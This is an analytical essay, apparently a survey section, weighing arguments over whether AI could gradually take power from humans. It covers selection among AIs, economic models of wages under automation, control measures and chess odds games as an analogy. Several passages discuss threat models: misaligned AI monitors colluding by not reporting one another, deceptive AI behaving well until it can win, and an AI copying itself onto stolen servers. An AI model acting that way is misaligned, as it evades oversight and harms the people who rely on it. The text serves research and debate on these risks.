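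Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that it matters who controls reproduction. Dogs evolved too, but people chose which dogs had puppies. Similarly, companies, regulators and customers mostly choose AIs that are helpful and obedient. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, also distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them.

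Müller and colleagues find the comparison with breeding less reassuring. Farmers selected for traits such as fur and milk, which had little effect on how controllable the animals were, whereas developers select for intelligence. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, they also warn that imperfect control over copying would favour the AIs best at escaping it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill need not bring a desire to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that runs a company, because a chess program can only choose moves.

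Whether selection by people would be strong enough depends partly on how often they catch bad behaviour. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AIs that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned AIs will grow faster unless regulators penalise them, developers retire them or customers go elsewhere.

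If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and remove 40 per cent of their resources, the misaligned AIs lose 20 per cent on average, which is more than the 10 per cent they save, so they die out. If monitors catch only a fifth of them, the average loss is 8 per cent and they spread. Using AIs from the same population as monitors is riskier, because misaligned monitors won't report others like themselves. Even if monitoring would otherwise catch half of the misaligned AIs, they would then die out only if they began as less than half of the population, and would take over if they began as more than half.

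The dispute over selfishness matters more to Hendrycks's argument than to Kulveit and colleagues'. A perfectly domesticated AI serves whoever bred it, often competing firms and states. An obedient system that helps a company do without staff, or a government do without soldiers, still weakens the influence that people had through their work.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a worker

Economists have long used the principle of *comparative advantage* to answer the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output.

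Suppose that in an hour a server can draft 100 contracts or answer 1,000 letters, while a person can draft one contract or answer 50 letters. Drafting a contract takes the server as long as answering 10 letters, but takes the person as long as answering 50, so the person should answer letters. An hour of the person's work saves the server three minutes, enough to draft five more contracts.

But those three minutes limit the person's pay. If server time costs $200 an hour, nobody will pay more than $10 for answering the 50 letters. If the price falls to $20 an hour, the limit falls to $1. The person still works just as well, still has a comparative advantage in letters and still makes five extra contracts possible. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from the trade, but the wage may be too low for anyone to live on.

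*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. The paper assumes that computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some of this work is a *bottleneck*, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are producing energy, advancing science, making decisions and maintaining national security. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is *supplementary*, meaning that the economy can keep growing even if this work doesn't increase.

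If AI specialised in some bottleneck tasks and left the rest to people, the amount of work AI did would grow with computing power while the amount people did stayed the same, until people were holding back the entire economy. It would then make economic sense to use computers for the human tasks as well. People could go on doing those tasks alongside AI, but they would earn only the value of the computing power they saved. Restrepo expects AI to eventually be used in all bottleneck work, which includes many of the jobs that give people power over others.

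Real wages in this model settle at a fixed level while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations per second, or very roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for everyone alive. The world's computers can currently perform about 10²¹, but one estimate of their long-run potential is 10⁵⁴. On these figures, human brains still have thousands of times the capacity of all computers, but could eventually supply only a negligible fraction of total computing capacity.

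### Whether workers would end up poorer

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AI, even with a shrinking share of total income, because they could always set up a zone without AI and live as they used to. They would choose to work in the AI economy only if it paid at least as well.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is gloomier about wages. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks, ranked by how much computing power each requires, and assume that computers learn to do progressively harder ones. At first, automation raises both productivity and wages. Past a certain point, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks, and pay drops to what machines would earn for the same work. Investment puts upward pressure on wages, because additional machines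 create more demand for whatever only people can do, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

In their simulations, whether full automation takes 5 years or 20, the economy grows about ten times as fast as it would on past trends, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks, but a long series of harder ones remains. Wages collapse there too, then recover once investment catches up.

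The two models disagree less than they appear to, because they start from different economies. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no computing power, where human skill is the only scarce input. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers already use machines and earn a premium because the machines can't do everything. Full automation removes that premium. Real workers also already use machines, so Restrepo's result doesn't show that they would keep today's wages.

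Restrepo's guarantee also fails if production needs other scarce inputs, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. A field can grow food or hold solar panels for a data centre, and the data centre's owner may be able to pay more for it than a farmer. Restrepo thinks AI would ease such shortages by expanding the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. That would help workers who own land more than those who rent their homes. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of an input such as minerals could eventually halt growth and make wages fall further.

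### New tasks and a preference for people

Automation has often created jobs that nobody foresaw, and it might do so again. Korinek and Suh accept that wages could rise forever if there is an endless supply of sufficiently complex tasks. But they doubt that new job titles are evidence of such a supply. "Prompt engineering", the job of writing instructions for AI, combines old abilities such as defining a goal, writing, reading and judging a result. An AI with these abilities could do the new job as soon as someone invented it. Human brains also have finite computing power, which suggests a limit to how complex a task people can do.

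A preference for human service could last longer, because a machine can't satisfy it by becoming more skilled. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which society might reserve for people even if AI could do them. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became possible.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is so firm. A patient who prefers a human therapist today might accept a tireless AI with the combined skill of the world's best therapists. If enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, the cost of that computing power limits the therapist's pay too. The case for human workers is stronger where being human is the point of the service, as at a live concert, or where the law requires a person.

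Reserving some jobs for humans by law could preserve some human control as well as wages. Korinek and Suh mention lawmakers among the jobs that society might decline to automate. People in such posts would keep some control over decisions, provided they made the decisions themselves and didn't simply sign what an AI had prepared. A country that did this would have to accept slower decisions than its rivals, which would expose it to the competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes.

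### Keeping ownership and votes

People who no longer earned much could live on what they owned. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of income is higher than the level that would maximise wages, so technology that reduced the share could still raise wages. But it warns that democracy could suffer if workers owned little of the capital. Restrepo suggests either taxing the gains to fund a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

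People can also lose ownership of capital without anyone confiscating it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which foreign investors can gradually acquire the capital stock. When profits from pricing power reach a quarter of output and the government doesn't tax them, foreigners end up owning about 80 per cent of the capital. A digital levy combined with a withholding tax reduces this to a little over 40 per cent. The new owners are other people, so the model doesn't show humanity as a whole losing its property to AI, but it does show that most people in a country could lose theirs through ordinary buying and selling, and that policy could prevent much of the loss.

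Voting is the other protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, accepts that AI may come to control much of the economy but points out that humans would still elect representatives and regulate it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections constrain governments partly because governments need the people who vote. Mohseni adds that a law can protect humans only if someone enforces it against stronger parties, so the protection depends largely on whether the enforcer cares about humans.

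In many democracies, retired people have secure pensions and considerable political influence although few employers need them, which suggests that income and influence can outlast usefulness at work. But the workers who pay for those pensions, and the officials who protect them, are mostly relatives of retired people or expect to retire themselves. An economy run by AI would lack that common interest unless people built it in. Horses had neither votes nor property, and Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

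### Delegation so far

Competition has already led AI developers to give up some control in exchange for performance. Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems that taught themselves. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but even the developers of modern systems don't fully understand how they work. Boudry points to a trend in the other direction, since developers usually retrain an AI that behaves deceptively, and newer models do better on alignment tests. Both trends can be real, and better behaviour may even speed up delegation, because people give more responsibility to a system they trust.

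The evidence on individual users is more direct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that the assistant might distort users' view of reality, replace their values with its own judgements or lead them to act against what they cared about. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms. That weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, since customers who choose pleasant and obedient AIs may also be choosing ones that impair their judgement.

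*Who's in Charge?* recognises that asking an AI for advice doesn't always mean giving up control. The same is true of institutions, so figures on how many firms, ministries or armed forces use AI reveal little about who makes their decisions. A bank that lets an AI assess loans still has human control if its staff understand the assessments and regularly overrule them. It has much less if they approve nearly everything, or if nobody remembers how to assess a loan without the AI. *Who's in Charge?* also expects people to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. During that stage, a person may remain formally in charge while making fewer and fewer of the decisions.

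Customers can abandon a technology even when a powerful company wants them to keep it. Microsoft once prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, but people moved to better browsers and the company retired it in 2022. Similarly, a firm that is unhappy with its AI may switch to a different AI rather than return its decisions to people. For people to take back a decision from AI, the firm must still have staff who can make it, and must be able to survive being slower or more expensive than its competitors.

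## The case that humans would keep the upper hand

Many people who expect AI to become extremely capable still expect humans to stay in charge. They argue that power takes generations to accumulate, that people will have AI tools of their own, that better planning gains little in an unpredictable world, and that early takeover attempts would fail where people could see them. These arguments don't require AI progress to stop, though some require it to be slow enough for people to follow.

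### Power that takes generations to build

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues that a society's strength comes from the science, technology, infrastructure and wealth that intelligence produces over time, rather than from raw intelligence itself. These gave Western empires their advantage, and a human without any of them is no match for most animals. A new AI, however clever, would start without them.

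Grace applies this to an AI inside the human economy. A person twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. Similarly, an AI somewhat more capable than people would usually gain more by selling its work than by keeping its inventions to itself, as a household gains more by taking jobs than by trying to found its own civilisation. Society would then benefit from the AI's inventions, while its owners would probably receive the pay.

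Among people, too, greater intelligence seems to be useful without bringing much control over others. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

Grace also applies the argument for an AI takeover to corporations. A large company pursues goals, does things no individual could do, seeks power and doesn't share all of humanity's values. By the same reasoning it should take over the world, yet people mostly keep the problems that companies cause within bounds. One reply is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or resign. The argument about AI then has to rely on that difference, not on superior ability alone. The comparison also becomes less reassuring if companies replace most of their staff with AI.

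Crawford's critics can reply that accumulated advantage is just intelligence applied over time, so an AI that thought much faster could accumulate its own much sooner. It would also start with most of humanity's written knowledge, and Grace guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than people do. But they would still need factories, which can't be downloaded. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, even though its makers didn't have to hide their work. Crawford's argument is therefore strong against an AI that starts from nothing in a secret laboratory, but much weaker against one that people have already put in charge of their factories.

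### People with tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI should be compared with people who use AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, calls AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, with people and organisations in control.

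Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably grow more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop that capability from turning into power. People who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about this, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to knowledge and tools, and since AI is one of those tools, they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

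A human teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the machine's speed and think few real tasks resemble chess. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the parts that require speed and keep people in charge of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor would supervise AI with methods borrowed from other kinds of engineering. Auditors can test an AI before it goes into service, and a circuit breaker can halt it when it crosses a set limit. Under the rule of "least privilege", the AI gets access only to what its current job requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. They don't want people to approve every decision, because reviewers would either approve everything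 without scrutiny or lose out to rivals who skipped the review.

Slow adoption would give people time to put these controls in place. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complicated models fail in unexpected ways. Epic, a medical software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

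The essay also responds to Hendrycks, who expects careful companies to lose to reckless ones, with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was known for its caution and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy and ordinary accidents, but it is a serious gap if the essay is used to argue that humans would win a conflict, because armed forces at war have unusually strong reasons to accept risk in exchange for speed.

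In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Doctors started using AI without waiting for hospitals, which may be slow to buy prediction software. One survey found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures may overstate the change, because they count occasional users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of total working hours.

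The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that a few adopters, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces, matter far more than the average one. An AI company faces few of the obstacles that slow a hospital down, and can use a new model in its own research almost immediately.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control measures such as auditing and monitoring would help while AI is close to human level, and could gain valuable time. It thinks they would fail against a much more capable AI, just as a good password fails against a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still worry about their staff's loyalty.

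Grace also compares AI with people who have tools, but makes weaker claims about this comparison. An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal on its own) can keep its goal in view at every step and loses no time passing work back and forth to a human. Someone good at mental arithmetic will do arithmetic more often than someone who has to find a calculator, though for a big financial decision, finding the calculator is worth the effort. Grace therefore expects people with tools to fall furthest behind when events move fast and least behind on large, important tasks that can wait for them, and a war would involve both.

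### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Parts of the 2025 essay are already out of date. It described unreliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents, and AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing more or less all the code at many companies. Yet these companies still needed engineers and released software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. AI agents have improved beyond the essay's description, but its claim that new capabilities are slow to produce results has held up reasonably well in software, where one would expect it to fail first.

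*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. For example, people who expected AI to take over most programming were right about the direction, but others overestimated the speed by predicting that engineers would be obsolete within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is separate from their argument about jobs. In May 2026, in a newsletter also named *AI as Normal Technology*, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted what they said about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied that their case on misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. That case depends on the *offence-defence balance* (whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more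 for the same effort) and on how well society can withstand attacks.

The argument is about human attackers, but it also applies to an AI that acts against people. An AI trying to break into a power company wouldn't have to wait for the company to adopt it. Slow adoption would help by limiting how much people had handed over to AI by then, but it wouldn't stop the attack.

Narayanan (2026) also said, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, that the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern. The example given was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. The September note explains why this matters for control. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define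 work in between. Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people many chances to see what is going on. A fully closed loop of self-improvement could remove those chances, so Narayanan thinks regulators should target it.

Narayanan doubts that even a closed loop would produce superintelligence, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project replied that it expected such a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would make the essay's calculations irrelevant. Much of their dispute is therefore about what happens inside a few AI companies, where the history of electricity is the least useful guide.

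### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), grant for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI with long-term goals of its own, but deny that it would have a large advantage over people with good tools. They distinguish work that others can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategy, which may take years to prove right or wrong. They expect AI to surpass people at many tasks of the first kind. At strategy they expect diminishing returns, because the world contains huge numbers of people reacting to one another, and beyond a certain point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

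Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. In chess, a program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that nobody could explain without listing an enormous number of possible moves. An AI executive might have a plan that is just as hard to explain, but its board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too chaotic for such plans to offer much benefit.

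Some support for this view comes from test scores that the Swedish army collected from men who later entered various occupations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above average, but earned only a third as much as the executives. So the people who make the longest-range decisions are not the ones with the highest scores. But executives of the smallest firms scored only about 0.4 above average, which suggests that ability does help people reach the top of large organisations. Since everyone in the data was human, the scores also can't show how a mind far outside the human range would do.

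Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance *headroom*, and points out that it varies by task. Nobody can beat a good player at noughts and crosses, and AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people do. If AI improves both prosecutors and defence lawyers, trials may end much as they do now. But a player in a contest needs only to be better than the opponent, so if only one side improves, a small difference in skill can decide the result. In chess, starting with enough extra pieces can make up for having less skill.

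Narayanan and Kapoor used the argument from unpredictability to predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They distrust most tests of persuasion because participants lose so little by being persuaded. In one test, the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many might do anyway. Persuading a whole movement to follow an AI would be harder still. If the AI led through a human spokesperson, it would depend on that person's loyalty, and if it paid its supporters, a government could freeze the money.

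The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting and persuasion must have limits, but sees no reason to think those limits are at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with good software then did better than individuals. Each record looked like a natural limit until someone broke it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply to the essay, says events have disproved the predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience, so people could argue for a long time about whether the predictions were wrong. If they were, the limits must be above human performance, but the difference may not be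 large enough to decide a conflict.

Barak and Edelman's remarks about training have held up less well. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train agents that write software and carry out long tasks. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that students often build simple operating systems as coursework. But they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents could work alone on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

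This makes it hard to argue that AI won't be able to follow a long plan. But it doesn't undermine Barak and Edelman's main distinction, because people can test an operating system as soon as it is finished, whereas an AI can't test a plan to take over the world without revealing its intentions.

A bigger problem for their argument is that a takeover may not need a brilliant strategy. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass current human performance in hacking and parts of scientific research, which are close to two of Bostrom's superpowers. A side that was much better at both might win with a simple plan that it adjusted as events unfolded. They answer that humans would have AI for these jobs too, and could use it to build provably secure software. The argument from unpredictability therefore works only if people have tools about as good as their opponent's and those tools stay on their side.

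### Early failures

Even geniuses rarely get something complicated right the first time, and an AI couldn't practice a takeover the way it can practice Go. If weaker systems tried first, they would probably fail, and people would learn from the attempt.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to weed out dangerous systems early, because an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI that took its instructions literally enough to turn the whole world into paperclips would fail at errands like this one, so it would never be trusted with a larger job.

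Grace describes a world in which power grabs start small. At first, AI does only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking. Many systems have no goals at all, most of the rest work on what their owners want, and little effort goes into seizing power. AI comes to do most of the thinking only after several decades, and by then people have had plenty of practice at stopping power grabs.

Grace also described a market in which customers mostly wanted tools like text and image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That part of the picture is out of date, because companies now sell agents that customers leave to work unattended. This shift makes an early, visible failure more likely, but it also puts more systems in a position to attempt something harmful.

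The usual objection is that a deceptive AI could pass the tests. Bostrom describes one that would behave well until it was able to win. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AIs to look for signs of deceit, which is more scrutiny than human conspirators face. How much this helps depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find.

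People may also notice a warning and do little about it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Its owner took it down briefly and then restored it. The AI Futures Project points out that millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one burst of public alarm about AI safety every year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. The triggers in September 2026 were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks talk of rogue superintelligence misdirects public concern. Repeated alarms could also make people less responsive to a real one.

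The AI Futures Project compares the situation with early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw that cases were rising exponentially and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Everyone had much the same figures, but many people still waited for more certainty.

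Governments sometimes learn quickly from failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new limits to halt trading in an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that some failures lead to action and others don't partly because some have clearer causes. When a self-driving car causes a crash, people can easily tell what went wrong and whom to blame. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act on them. If investigators caught an AI copying itself onto stolen servers, the case would probably be as clear as a car crash. If people gradually handed decisions over to AI, there would be plenty of warning signs but no agreement about what they meant, as with social media.

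## How far skill can make up for fewer resources

Chess players have long used *odds games*, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, to make games between unequal opponents worth playing. Computers now play far better than any person, so odds games between people and computers give a rough measure of how much skill it takes to make up for fewer resources. War and politics provide less clear evidence because there are only a few historical cases, and they differ in many ways at once.

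Chess players commonly count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so a full set without the king is worth 39. Elo ratings measure skill, rising and falling with a player's results. A casual player might have a rating of 1,100, a master about 2,200 and the best human player a little over 2,800.

### A standard engine without its queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal describes playing odds games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. Titotal's rating was about 1,100 and Stockfish's about 3,549. With equal pieces, those ratings give titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game.

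When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it played without two bishops, each side won about half the games. When it was missing a rook, titotal lost about twenty games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about thirty more to get a win. When it was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

Titotal's method was to avoid serious blunders and swap pieces at every opportunity. Against Stockfish without a queen, titotal began with 39 points to 30, a lead of 30 per cent. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the score would be 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped less because rooks start in the corners and usually matter late in the game. By the time titotal's came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

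Robert Miles compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of the fight, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. Titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster with an extra queen, and that there will always be some shortage of resources too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

However, the experiment probably overstates how much a queen is worth. Stockfish searches for the best move against an opponent who plays as well as it does. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against such an opponent, so its search does little to favor moves that would confuse an amateur. A strong human player giving odds would complicate the game and wait for mistakes.

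### Training a program to exploit mistakes

The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, set out to make it play odds games in this way. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they used ordinary Leela for the first year with a "contempt" setting, which makes it play as if its opponent were weaker. They then trained new versions for particular handicaps, and these versions were much stronger.

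Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches that show the difference made by training for odds games. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played ordinary Leela, which used the contempt setting and started without a knight. Navara won six games, lost two and drew two. In December 2024 Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played a version trained for odds games. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven. In the games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 4.5 points out of 6 and Liang scored 2 out of 10.

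Navara had prepared unusually well, which may explain part of the difference. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about computer chess, reports that Navara played through more than 250 games by hand and drew up five rules, such as exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions simple and quiet. But later grandmasters who tried the new version at the same speed did about as badly as Liang.

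Larger handicaps also became less of an obstacle. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Nakamura lost 14 to 2 when Leela played without a knight, and 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook. They drew a match of even faster games in which Leela played without its queen.

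These results weaken titotal's evidence, but they also show that general skill at chess was not enough. Ordinary Leela was already far above human level when it lost to Navara. To beat similar players from a knight down, it needed training for that situation using programs that imitate human players, and an AI could not rehearse a takeover in the same way.

### The Jerusalem match

The best test of a larger handicap in slow games took place at the Jerusalem chess club on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the results of 38 games that nineteen people played against Leela, which was missing a rook in 31 of them. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one graphics card. Wins and draws earned prize money, and the organisers took precautions against cheating.

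Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings ranged from 1,900 to 2,463 and averaged 2,166. From these results, the organisers calculated that Leela had performed like a player rated 2,321, or 155 points above its opponents' average.

The Elo formula turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. If D is the stronger player's lead in rating, the expected score per game is:

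1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 155 points, 10^(−155/400) is about 0.41, so the formula predicts a score of 1/1.41, or about 71 per cent. Leela scored 18 points from wins and 4 from draws, for a total of 22 out of 31, which is also 71 per cent. The organisers calculated the 155-point lead from that score, so the match is not an independent test of the formula.

The formula does help show how much the rook was worth. Top chess programs have ratings of about 3,500. With equal pieces, a player rated 2,166 could expect to score roughly one point in two thousand games against such a program. With an extra rook, the Jerusalem players scored 9 points in 31 games. The rook therefore made up for very roughly 1,200 points of the rating difference, but not all of it.

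Humans won by simplifying the position until their extra material decided the game. Leela won mostly through complicated tactics that a master could usually have found with enough time. Every human winner had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent on Lichess, the website that hosted the games, while some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. A score of 97 per cent is less demanding than it sounds, because Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move changes the chance of winning, and a small error hardly changes that chance for a player who is a rook ahead.

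Twelve of the seventeen people who played rook-odds games were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do, so Leela may have played better than its performance rating suggests. Its performance rating against titled players was 2,417. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 if it were missing a rook, or about 2,600 if it were missing a knight. On these estimates, the very best players would be favourites in slow games at either handicap. Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, had written a month earlier that the best humans would still win such games with only an extra knight, but that Leela's developers expected it to beat them one day without a rook (Blass, 2025).

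### Thinking time helps the defender

People do much better against Leela when they have longer to think.

| Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Time for each human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2,473 | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average 2,166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move | 22 out of 31 |
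| Rook | Players in the world top 50, average 2,714 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 44.5 out of 59 |

Benjamin and Caruana each played in January 2025. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's account of Benjamin's match, and Kaufman reported Caruana's games in the same discussion. Caruana was a much stronger player than Benjamin but did far worse, which suggests that thinking time mattered more than the difference in their strength.

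At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in the slow games at Jerusalem, a difference of about 600 points. With that gap, a player who scored evenly against Leela in slow games would score about 3 per cent in fast ones. Leela took only a second or two over most moves at both speeds, so the difference comes almost entirely from humans playing better with more time. By the estimate of Kaufman's project, people play about 500 points better in slow games even without odds, so the handicap seems to add only a little to the usual benefit of extra time.

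The matches in 2026 have been fast. In March, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games, with Leela giving up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 points to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped a great deal.

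In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little because people overlook simple things when hurried. Kaufman agreed that Leela would perform several hundred points worse in long games, but said that few titled players would play such games for a small prize and that cheating in them would be harder to detect.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the much larger collection of casual online games makes Leela look too strong. People who win consistently tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose find the games interesting and keep playing. Some copy Leela's speed and play worse than usual. Others resign early because the game doesn't affect their rating and they can start another immediately. In one set of results, a single person played more than a thousand games. The Jerusalem match avoids most of these problems because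 everyone played a set schedule for money.

Leela could also improve. According to *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, Leela plays as if every opponent had a fixed level of skill, and it ignores the clock. A version that accounted for its opponent's remaining time and usual mistakes would probably win more often.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

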